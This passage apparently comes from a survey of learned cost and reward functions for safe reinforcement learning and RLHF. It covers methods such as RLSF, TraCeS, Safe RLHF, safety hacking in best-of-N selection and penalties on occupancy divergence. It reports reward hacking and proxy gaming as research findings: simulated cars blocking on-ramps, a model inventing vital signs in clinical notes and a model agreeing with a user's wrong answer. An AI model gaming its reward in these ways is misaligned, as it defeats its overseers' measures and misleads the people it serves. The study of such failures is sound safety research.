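If the labels are correct, a truly unsafe step never occurs in a safe segment, so its estimate is 0 and its cost is 1. But a harmless step can also be wrongly given a cost of 1. If robots pass through a harmless doorway in 40 safe segments and 60 unsafe ones, its estimate is 0.4 and its cost is 1. Shorter segments help by separating the doorway from whatever happened later.

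If every kind of step has a correct label, all the errors are therefore false alarms, and a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. The false alarms also make the policy too cautious. Chirra and colleagues found that raising the limit recovered some reward, but a designer wouldn't know how far to raise it.

RLSF also reduces the labelling work by showing people only runs that contain enough unfamiliar states. It converts each state into a short binary code, so that similar states tend to share a code, and counts the codes in runs people have already labelled. Requests for labels become rarer as the agent's behaviour becomes familiar. With about 1,950 requests, this method did better than choosing runs at random or by the classifier's uncertainty, each with 2,000 requests.

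When a simple robot and a car drove to goals among obstacles, agents trained with RLSF earned 94% and 89%, respectively, of the reward earned by agents trained on the true cost, and incurred a similar true cost. When the robots had to push a box, the RLSF agents earned at most half the reward of the agents trained on the true cost. The comparison is slightly unfair to RLSF because it uses RLSF's average over six training runs but the best run with the true cost.

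These were the hardest tasks in the study, but they didn't test credit assignment, because the labeller marked every step. The researchers needed labels this detailed because the obstacles were small and contact with them was brief. In an easier task, where the simple robot circles inside a boundary, RLSF had only one label per run. It earned a reward of 36.4, compared with 45.3 when training used the true cost, and broke the rule on 1.9% of steps instead of 0.4%.

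In these experiments, a script supplied all the labels by reading the simulator's own cost and answering as a perfectly attentive person would. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is often noisy and recommend tests with people.

### Following the probability that a run is safe

RLSF must be given the cost limit, but *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) drops this requirement. Its labeller says only whether a whole run was acceptable, and its model has to learn both what counts as a cost and how much cost is too much.

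As a run unfolds, the model estimates the probability $P_t$ that the run is still safe after step $t$. It then gives each step a cost equal to

$$c_t = -\log\frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}}, \qquad P_{-1}=1.$$

Suppose the estimated probabilities over four steps are 0.98, 0.97, 0.30 and 0.29. The costs are about 0.02, 0.01, 1.17 and 0.03, so nearly all the cost falls on the third step, where the probability drops sharply. The probabilities can never rise, on the assumption that later good behaviour can't undo earlier harm. Training keeps the expected total cost below $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105, so roughly 90% or more of runs should be safe.

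Low and Kumar tested the method on 12 simulated tasks with a true limit of 25, which the model was never given. The average true cost ended up below 25 on every task. The table shows reward and true cost on four of the tasks.

| Task | True cost and limit known | RLSF, limit known | TraCeS, neither known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot circles inside a boundary | reward 46.6, cost 21.5 | 41.9, 1.6 | 43.2, 16.2 |
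| Car circles inside a boundary | 18.3, 23.5 | 14.3, 33.8 | 17.4, 11.3 |
| Four-legged robot runs | 3,313, 14.4 | 2,221, 5.8 | 2,885, 19.5 |
| Two-legged robot walks | 2,682, 10.3 | 2,798, 0.3 | 2,211, 24.1 |

TraCeS was better than RLSF at earning reward within the limit on the first three tasks, and worse on the last. On the last task, it used 5,735 labelled runs, compared with 15,227 for RLSF. At 30 seconds per run, a person would still need 48 hours to label the runs for TraCeS, and 127 hours for RLSF. Here too, a script supplied the labels.

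The learned costs usually peaked around the point where a run's true total reached 25, with smaller spikes at other violations. This is reasonable given the labels, because a run with 24 violations counts as safe. But if each violation were a collision with a person, the 25th would do no more harm than the first. The learned cost function includes the labeller's tolerance, so a designer who later wanted a stricter limit would need new labels.

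### Spreading a stop signal over earlier steps

Supervisors of real machines often label runs unintentionally, by pressing the stop button when something goes wrong. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) learn from records of such runs without collecting new ones. Every stopped run has a total cost of 1, and every other run a total of 0.

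Their method, RCI, trains a network to predict this total from the part of the run seen so far. The cost of a step is the change in the prediction, $\hat C_t - \hat C_{t-1}$, and the last step absorbs any remaining error. If the predictions for a stopped run are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, the costs of the four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 1. Since the totals don't change, Gelo and colleagues prove that the best policy under the limit doesn't change either. The step costs provide a warning signal for training before the accident, instead of a single signal at the end.

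They tested RCI on simulated motorway driving and on a robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a hazardous sphere. RCI reduced violations about fivefold with no statistically significant loss of reward, though a test on so few training runs could easily miss a moderate loss. They did not train an agent on a true cost for every step, so the results don't show how much safety was lost by relying on stop signals instead.

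A program again acted as the supervisor. For example, it stopped the car as soon as the car came within 0.2 units of another vehicle. To imitate human error, the researchers shifted the stops by up to 15 steps or reversed 20% of the safety labels. RCI's violation rate changed less than the rates of the two other methods that learned from the stops.

Gelo and colleagues warn that the redistributed costs reflect statistical associations rather than causes. If reckless drivers in the recordings prefer the left lane, driving there can acquire a cost even when it is harmless.

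### Comparisons give an order without amounts

People often find it easier to say which of two runs was worse than to judge one alone. The usual way to turn such choices into costs is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,C_1-C_2}},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the runs' total costs. Training adjusts the costs to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

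A cost limit applies to the average, however, and a model can rank runs correctly but get their average cost wrong. Suppose the limit is 20 and four runs have true costs of 5, 10, 15 and 90. The average is 30, so the policy breaks the limit. A model that estimates the costs as 5, 10, 15 and 22 gets every comparison right and identifies the only run over 20, but its average is 13, which is within the limit.

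According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, this happens in practice because true costs often have a long tail. For example, a robot that hits one obstacle tends to be in a bad position and hit more. The standard model tends to learn a symmetrical spread of costs instead. The proposed fix is a *dead zone*, where training pushes the cost of an unsafe run above a margin $\delta$ rather than just above 0, which stretches the upper end of the spread. The table shows the true cost of the trained agents on three tasks.

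| Task | Limit | Trained on the true cost | Standard comparison model | With dead zone | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to goals | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 8.2 |
| Push a box | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 20.1 |
| Press buttons | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 4.3 |

The standard model led to violations of the limit in five of six tasks, while the dead-zone version stayed within it in all six. The margin needs tuning, since a margin of 2 made the agents too cautious. The method also assumes people's answers contain no mistakes.

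The RLSF agent kept costs low here by leaving most of the task undone. Its reward for driving to goals was 5.8, compared with 23.5 for the agent trained on the true cost. In RLSF's own tests, the two agents came close on a similar task, but those tests used a label for every step and a cost limit of 40. The coarser labels here probably explain much of the difference.

An easier way to get comparisons is to use a small set of known bad runs, such as recordings of cars going through red lights. In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) train a cost model to assign these a higher cost than runs from a large unlabelled set. Some of the unlabelled runs are just as dangerous, so some of the comparisons are wrong. These errors did not hurt performance in their tests, probably because the unlabelled runs are safer on average.

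### A separate cost model for chatbots

Developers had already been training language models on comparisons for years, using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers, software fits a reward model to the choices, and training steers the language model towards answers with a high reward. But a single choice mixes judgements of helpfulness and safety. A detailed answer to a question about becoming a serial killer is more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful.

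Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to judge the two separately. The workers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, where safe meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the other labels trained a cost model $C$ with the loss

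$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(C(y_w)-C(y_l))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s_w C(y_w)) + \log \sigma(s_l C(y_l))\big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer of a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one. The label $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a number into a probability. The first term ranks the two answers by harm, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The second pushes the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe ones below it, which makes zero a natural limit for the cost.

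Ideally, every answer would have a cost below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier to limit the average cost, with an adjustable safety margin. Without the margin, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 would pass, since their average is −0.1.

"Safe RLHF" trained Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, in three rounds, with new labels each time and new attack prompts from the second round on. The share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. Seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse balance between helpfulness and safety than a weight adjusted during training. Harm fell much less when a plain safety classifier was used as the cost, which suggests that people's rankings of answers by harmfulness carried useful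 information beyond the safe/unsafe labels.

Alpaca-7B is now very old, but researchers still build on the design of Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model satisfies its constraint, and sets out to provide one. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing its weights.

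### Cost functions written by a language model

A designer can also describe the danger in words and have a language model write the cost function as code. As with a hand-written cost function, people can read this code, but it can leave out part of the danger.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *E2CFD*, gave a language model a description of the task, the safety requirement and the original reward and cost code. The steps are as follows:

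1. The language model writes several candidate cost functions, which join some imperfect ones written by people.
2. A program discards code with syntax errors, and a person rejects candidates that contradict the safety requirement.
3. The researchers train an agent briefly with each remaining candidate and score its behaviour.
4. They add the candidates together, weighted by score, and give the result to the language model as a starting point for the next round.

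On a Safety Gym task where a simple robot drives to a goal, ordinary reinforcement learning produced 0.22 hazard exposures per run. The best version of E2CFD produced none, and the robot always reached the goal. That version also compared well with the two best hand-designed cost functions.

This is weak evidence that language models write better costs than people do. The hazards never moved, there was only one task, and the starting pool included human work. A language model also wrote the function that scored the agents, and the choice of that function mattered. With a different scoring function, the robot reached the goal in only 87% of runs in one test. Wang and colleagues say that the language model often overlooks requirements because the prompt is incomplete, which is why they kept the human check.

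### A learned score against written rules in driving

*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the few direct comparisons between a learned score and a hand-written one. Its model takes an image from the car's front camera and a planned path, writes out its reasoning and grades the path. Five of its seven grades imitate the terms of the NAVSIM score, such as collisions and progress. The other two measure whether the car follows its navigation command and whether it obeys traffic law.

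Here too, the labels came from software rather than people. A simulator and simple formulas produced six of the grades. A larger language model, Qwen3.5, graded legality using a written principle, giving 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. The comparison therefore shows how well a learned copy of the rules works, but provides little evidence about human judgement.

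The researchers trained the same driving model with three different rewards and tested each version in Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark in which the car's actions affect what happens next. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. The success rate is the percentage of routes finished in time without infractions. Efficiency compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic, and comfort measures how smoothly the car drives. Higher values are better for driving score, success rate and comfort.

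| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Efficiency | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5 | 122.1 | 42.9 |
| Learned score | 51.4 | 20.8 | 124.0 | 19.2 |
| Written rules | 55.0 | 25.0 | 124.4 | 14.8 |
| Written rules plus the learned command and legality grades | 57.1 | 27.2 | 128.3 | 11.4 |

The written rules beat their learned copy, as expected, since the rules could use the simulator's exact positions while the copy had only a camera image and had never been trained on this benchmark. On a real road, the rules would have to rely on the car's own perception, and their advantage could shrink.

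Adding the two learned grades helped, probably because they cover things the original NAVSIM score leaves out. That does not show that a model has to learn them, because the extended NAVSIM score has a written rule for traffic lights, which the researchers did not test. The gain of 2.1 points is also small, and there is no indication of how much the results vary between training runs. Comfort fell with every reward, and it fell most with the combination that produced the best driving.

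A second comparison, on NAVSIM itself, gave a similar result. Two models trained on the learned score reached 82.2 and 86.8 out of 100, and the same models trained on the rules reached 83.3 and 87.9. This test favours the rules because they also determine the final mark.

DriveCritic's judgements matched a human annotator's better, which is the closest result in favour of learning the cost, but the researchers did not train a car on those judgements.

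### When raters disagree

Unlike simulated labellers, people disagree with each other. Among the crowdworkers in the study by Dai and colleagues, the agreement rate was 66.53% for safety and 69.00% for helpfulness, but 61.65% when they gave one overall preference instead. The researchers checked a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the combined ones. Asking narrower questions evidently increases agreement, but much disagreement remains.

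A rough calculation shows what such a rate could mean. Suppose each question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each rater independently gives the correct one with probability $q$. Two raters then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

An agreement rate of 66.5% implies that $q$ is about 0.79, so each rater is wrong about a fifth of the time. The majority of three raters would be right 88% of the time.

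Combining many raters' labels only works if the raters make their mistakes independently. Some raters share a tendency to mistake African American English for toxic language, and adding more raters like them makes the wrong label look more certain. In other cases there may be no correct answer. A nervous passenger and a confident one can watch the same overtake and sincerely disagree about whether it was safe, and a majority vote adopts the larger group's tolerance for risk.

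People may also judge behaviour by different criteria. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) argues that real preferences reflect an unknown mixture of objectives, and that Safe RLHF avoids this difficulty only by collecting a separate type of label for each objective. If one rater prefers a run because it was fast and another because it was gentle, a cost model fitted to their choices will measure some blend of speed and gentleness.

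### Harms that raters cannot see

In RLSF, whether a hazardous step gets a cost depends on how often raters miss the hazard. Suppose they overlook it in a share $m$ of the segments that contain it, and those segments contain no other hazard. The estimated probability that the step is safe then settles at $m$. If raters miss the hazard 30% of the time, the estimate is 0.3 and the step still gets a cost of 1. If they miss it 60% of the time, the estimate is 0.6 and the cost is 0. More labels of the same kind only bring the estimate closer to 0.6. Selecting runs by novelty doesn't help, because runs full of familiar states are never sent back to raters.

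DriveReward's model can misjudge behaviour because it is shown only the view in front of the car. It cannot detect a cyclist alongside, for example. The language model that judged legality also used the front view, although it was given the rule-based scores and markings that showed collisions as well. Chen and colleagues suggest adding more cameras and laser sensors.

Crowdworkers can also miss harms that only an expert would recognise or that develop over time. They may approve a fluent medical answer that gives the wrong dose, because only a pharmacist would notice the error. Safe RLHF dealt only with single questions and answers, so its raters had no chance to object to advice that becomes dangerous over a long conversation. The figure of 2.45% for harmful answers after training also came from crowdworkers, so any harm they could not recognise is missing from that figure as well as from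 the cost model.

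## How optimisation enlarges small errors in a cost

A few self-driving cars can smooth the traffic around them. Average speed is a plausible measure of how well they do it, because higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained simulated cars to raise average speed, and the cars learned to block the motorway on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely, which raised the average, while everyone on the ramps stood still. Total commute time was about 25 times worse than with cars that drove like people.

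Training produced the one kind of behaviour for which speed was a bad measure, which was stopping on an on-ramp indefinitely. Data on ordinary driving would not have revealed the problem, because people hardly ever do this.

Optimisation enlarges small errors in a cost function because an optimiser selects the behaviour with the lowest specified cost. That cost can be low because the behaviour is harmless or because the function underestimates its harm. Suppose that 100 plans all have a true cost of 10, and that a model's estimates follow a bell curve around 10 with a standard deviation of 2. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest will be about 5. If a planner picks the plan with that estimate, the plan's true cost will be about twice its estimated cost.

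A written cost tends to fail on behaviour its designer never imagined, and a learned cost on behaviour missing from its data. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes rewards that were fitted directly to the true reward on an expert's runs, yet often relied on features that would mislead an agent in new conditions. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can work for the policy trained alongside it and still fail to train a new policy from scratch. These results concern rewards, but a reward that is too high has the same effect as a cost that is too low.

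### Safety hacking

Optimisation does not require training. For example, a chat service can draw $N$ answers from a language model, drop those that a safety model rejects, and return the remaining answer that a reward model scores highest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies what happens when both the safety model and the reward model make mistakes. It defines *safety hacking* as returning an unsafe answer that passes the safety model. The term does not imply that the language model intends anything.

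The problem can be divided into two parts. *Contamination* is the unsafe material that the safety model lets through. *Amplification* is the extra chance that the system returns this material because it picks the answer with the highest reward.

Let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the probability that a single answer is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above $t$. Let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same probability for an unsafe answer. For every threshold $t$, the theorem gives

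$$P(\text{unsafe answer returned}) \;\ge\; \big(1-\Psi_A(t)\big)^N - \big(1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t)\big)^N.$$

The right-hand side is the probability that, among the answers that pass, at least one unsafe answer scores above $t$ and no safe one does. In that case, the system has to return an unsafe answer.

If $t$ is the highest reward that any safe answer can get, $\Psi_A(t)$ is 0 and the bound becomes $1-(1-\Psi_B(t))^N$. Suppose each answer has a 0.01 probability of being unsafe, passing the filter and outscoring every safe answer. The system then returns an unsafe answer with probability at least 0.63 at $N=100$ and at least 0.99 at $N=500$.

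The probability of safety hacking approaches 1 even if unsafe answers don't beat every possible safe answer, as long as there are thresholds $t_N$ for which $N\Psi_A(t_N)\to 0$ and $N\Psi_B(t_N)\to\infty$ as $N$ grows. This means that when the system draws enough answers, at least one unsafe answer almost certainly exceeds the threshold, and almost certainly no safe answer does.

More draws can also make the system safer. If each draw has a 0.01 probability of producing a safe answer that outscores every unsafe one, the chance of returning an unsafe answer is at most 0.37 with $N=100$ draws and below 0.01 with $N=500$.

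Wachi and colleagues first tested this in a toy simulation. Each draw had a 39% chance of producing a safe answer that passed the filter, a 1% chance of an unsafe answer that passed, and a 60% chance of an answer that the filter rejected. The unsafe answers had a lower true reward, but the reward model's errors on them were five times as large as on safe answers. With one draw, 2.3% of the returned answers were unsafe. With 8,192 draws, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. When the errors were the same size for safe and unsafe answers, safety hacking disappeared by 32 draws.

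With real language models, the effect was much smaller. The researchers drew up to 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from public safety tests and used a separate classifier to decide which were unsafe. With a reward model called Beaver, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% for one draw to 13.4% for 256. With another, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%.

Both reward models ranked the same filtered answers, so contamination was identical and only the ranking can explain the reversal. At 256 draws, cases where no safe answer had passed the filter accounted for 1.6 percentage points with either model. Cases where an unsafe answer outscored a safe one accounted for 11.7 points with Beaver and 5.3 with Skywork. A filter's error rate therefore doesn't determine how often a system returns unsafe answers, and a developer who changes the reward model needs to test the whole system again.

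Beaver, the reward model from Safe RLHF, scores only helpfulness, which probably explains part of the difference. Skywork's good result may not hold beyond 256 draws, though, and the classifier that labelled the answers also makes mistakes.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers often judge a safety or reward model by its average error on a test set. Wachi and colleagues prove that safety hacking can remain likely however small this error is. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is unsafe but passes the filter, and the reward model gives it 1 point instead of 0. If the model correctly gives every other answer 0, its root-mean-square error is only 0.01. Yet a system that draws 30,000 answers and returns the one with the highest score will return an unsafe answer about 95% of the time.

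Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, find the same problem in training. They simplify training to a formula in which a model that produced answer $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ ends up producing it with probability proportional to

$$\pi(x)\,e^{\beta j(x)},$$

where $j(x)$ is the score from a judge and $\beta$ measures how strongly training follows the score. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's answers are bad, and that the judge gives them 1 point instead of −1 and correctly gives good answers 0. The judge's mean squared error is 0.004. After training with $\beta=10$, about 96% of the model's answers are bad.

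They also show when a low error is enough. Let $h$ be the true reward, $r$ the judge's score after people have corrected it, and $\rho$ the distribution of answers that people checked. Compared with a model trained on $h$, the loss from training on $r$ is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\; C\; \mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(h-r).$$

The variance measures the judge's remaining error on the checked answers. The *coverage factor* $C$ is the largest ratio between an answer's probability after training on $r$, $h$ or any mixture of them and its probability under $\rho$. If training could make an answer a million times more common than in the checked sample, $C$ is at least a million, and even a tiny error on the checked answers doesn't guarantee that training will go well. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a related bound for choosing the best of $N$ answers, which grows with the reward model's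 largest error. Both are upper bounds, so a large value doesn't mean that training will go wrong.

Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore recommend checking the answers that training might favour, a method they call *envelope sampling*. For each answer, they take the highest probability it could reach under any plausible correction of the judge. They then sample answers in proportion to these values, which brings in more of the rare ones.

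One experiment trained a small language model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded notes for completeness, which included recording vital signs, so the model could raise its score by inventing them. Before training, another language model revised the judge's instructions using eight graded notes. When those eight were ordinary notes, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. When they were chosen by envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0%. A language model supplied the reference grades because physicians could not review thousands of notes.

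In a second experiment, the judge rewarded agreement with a user who believed a wrong answer to a trivia question. Training on this judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels from envelope sampling lowered it to 2.1%. The model could choose only between the right answer and the user's, which made the judge's mistakes much easier to find than they would be in open-ended text.

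Envelope sampling needs a model already optimised against the flawed judge, or a way to calculate what that model would do. It also assumes that the true reward is within a certain distance of the judge's score, which developers usually can't verify.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another remedy is to limit how far optimisation can move a system from behaviour that people already understand. Wachi and colleagues start with the answers that pass the filter, of which a share $\kappa$ is unsafe. They measure how strongly a selection rule concentrates on some of these answers by

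$$C^{\sharp} = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\sharp}(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\sharp}(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before selection by reward and $\pi(y)$ its probability afterwards. With no selection, $C^{\sharp}$ is 1. Picking at random from the higher-scoring half of the answers makes it 2. The probability of returning an unsafe answer is then at most

$$\kappa + \sqrt{(C^{\sharp}-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}.$$

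With $\kappa=1\%$ and $C^{\sharp}=2$, the bound is about 11%, however many answers the system draws. That is a worst case, and picking from the higher-scoring half could not raise the share of unsafe answers above 2%. Even with no selection, 1% of the returned answers are unsafe, because the method doesn't remove contamination.

In the toy simulation, a selection rule designed to limit $C^{\sharp}$ kept safety hacking between 1.5% and 2.4% for every number of draws. The rule also prevents the system from fully using a good reward model. With Skywork and 256 draws, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% when taking the highest-scoring answer.

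Laidlaw and colleagues apply the same idea to agents that take many steps. They call a reward a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward on the behaviour of a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. They define reward hacking as when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

One way to keep a new policy close to the base policy is to compare their *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of the states it visits and the actions it takes there, with later steps usually counting for less. Comparing only the actions chosen in each state can miss a dangerous change. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range, so the two policies had very different occupancy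 measures.

Let $G$ be the policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and $\tilde G$ its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. As long as the new policy does only things that the base policy sometimes does,

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how far the new occupancy measure is from the base policy's, and equals $C^{\sharp}-1$ when applied to the answers above. Suppose that $\chi^2=1$ and the proxy reward rises by 0.9 standard deviations. The true reward must then rise by at least 0.38 standard deviations if its correlation with the proxy is 0.8, but the guaranteed rise is only 0.07 if the correlation is 0.5.

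Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments, with a penalty on the divergence. The table shows the true reward (higher is better).

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Blood glucose (thousands) | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, staying close in actions (KL divergence) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
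| Proxy, staying close in occupancy ($\chi^2$) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Keeping the policy's occupancy close to the base policy's prevented reward hacking in all four settings. In traffic and glucose control, this method improved on the base policy by about 85% as much as training on the true reward did. In pandemic control, the figure was only 11%. The comparison is biased in the method's favour, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the penalty strength, as in the tests of side-effect penalties.

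The penalty developers usually apply to language models uses *KL divergence*, which grows much more slowly than $\chi^2$ when a rare answer becomes common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, which means that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so a reward above a million turns up once in a trillion answers. A model that gives such answers one time in 1,000 raises its average reward by about 1,000 or more. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.02, a tenth of what results from picking the better of two random answers, while its $\chi^2$ divergence is about a million. The other 999 in every 1,000 answers are no better than before, so the higher reward brings almost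 no real improvement.

Kwa and colleagues prove that easing the KL penalty improves the answers without limit if the errors have light tails and are unrelated to true quality, and if quality itself has no upper limit. They examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. However, they think real errors are probably related to quality.

### Treating the written function as evidence

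*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer tests the reward function on terrain that has only grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, for which the function returns an arbitrary value, and drives straight through it. A robot can instead take into account that its designer may have forgotten something.

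*Inverse reward design* treats the written function as evidence about what the engineer wanted in the places they had in mind. If $\tilde w$ is the set of weights the engineer wrote and $w^*$ the set they should have written, the method assumes

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory the robot would follow in the training world under $\tilde w$, $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features along it, such as squares of grass, and $\beta$ measures how good the engineer is at writing rewards. The engineer is therefore likely to write a function that leads to truly good behaviour in the training world.

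The training world contains no lava, so every weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there, and the written function gives no evidence about which weight is right. Suppose a shortcut crosses two squares of lava and saves four steps, each worth 1 point. The shortcut is 4 points better if each lava square has a weight of 0, but 36 points worse if the weight is −20. The robot plans for the worst of the plausible weights, so it goes around.

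In small grid worlds, robots using this method reliably avoided lava when they had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. They did much worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into familiar types, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The drawback is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would also go around a giant pot of gold. They suggest asking the designer about such cases, which would take some of the designer's time but could recover the lost reward.

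The method also assumes that the designer's written function is right for the training world. If a robot broke vases there and the function didn't penalise it, the robot would treat the missing penalty as evidence that broken vases are acceptable. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) instead infers from the written reward what the designer expected to happen.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) correct a written reward function without assuming that it works well, even in training. They train a policy on it and ask people to compare the policy's runs with those of a reference policy. Software then learns a correction to add to the written reward. When the written reward ranks two runs in the wrong order, the software tends to lower the reward of the worse run instead of raising that of the better one. On a set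 of reward-hacking benchmarks, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But someone has to see the bad behaviour before the method can correct it, so the early rounds should be run in a simulator.

### Acting on uncertainty

A system can also be cautious wherever its estimates are unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several models to estimate the value of each action and collects several reward ratings for it. The agent then picks the action with the highest

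$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average estimated value, $\sigma_m$ the disagreement between models and $\sigma_h$ the disagreement between raters. The other symbols are weights that the designer chooses.

In a 10 by 10 grid with three traps that offered a misleading reward, the method reduced trap visits by 93.6% compared with a standard agent. The observed reward fell from about 166 to 1.2. Much of the lost reward was the misleading reward from the traps, so the drop overstates what the agent gave up. Singha also reports the true return on a smaller grid, where it improved from −19.8 to −4.0. The raters were programs written to disagree about the traps, so the experiment's design supplied the warning the method needed.

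The formula is unsuitable for harms that appear as negative values, because greater uncertainty makes the denominator larger and so moves a negative score closer to zero. Suppose that an action has an estimated value of −8 and enough uncertainty to make the denominator 11. Its score is about −0.7, so the agent prefers it to an action whose value is known to be −1.

Uncertainty about a cost should raise its estimate. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) does this by training several cost models and comparing a cautious upper estimate with the limit. If five models estimate a policy's cost at 10, 11, 12, 12 and 30, the average is 15 and the standard deviation is about 8. Under a limit of 20, the policy passes on the average but fails when one standard deviation is added. The method rules out some safe policies, which can lower the reward. It also can't catch a harm that all the models miss, because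 their estimates are then all low.

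## Finding the gap before and after deployment

When a cost function misses a harm, its value stays low, so designers can't detect the gap from that value alone. They need to assess the same behaviour another way, by asking people, using a different sensor or running a test with a known answer. The table lists the main checks in the order a designer would run them.

| When | Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
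|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Compare the cost's ranking of obvious pairs with people's | Wrong rankings of cases that somebody thought of | Harms that nobody thought of |
| Before training | Measure the distance to a trusted cost | Where a substitute departs from the original | Mistakes that both share |
| During training | Track a measure that training does not use | When the score and the behaviour part | Harms that neither measure registers |
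| After deployment | Review random samples of passed and blocked behaviour | How common each kind of error is | Very rare failures |
| Before or after deployment | Search for failures on purpose | Rare failures | How often they happen |
| After a failure | Score the harmful run and a corrected version | Whether the cost, its weight or the training is at fault | Whether other failures exist |

### Pairs that people rank without hesitation

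The easiest check requires no training. The designer writes two runs or texts that differ in one respect, where almost everyone would agree which is better, and computes the cost of each. For a delivery robot, the pair could be a slow and a fast crossing of a busy corridor. Within minutes, the designer would see that counting steps favours the fast crossing. Knox and colleagues compared another such pair, the crash and the parked car, and their other seven checks also belong at this stage.

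The harmful and harmless texts should differ as little as possible. If the harmful one contains a slur and the harmless one is about gardening, even a crude word list will rank them correctly.

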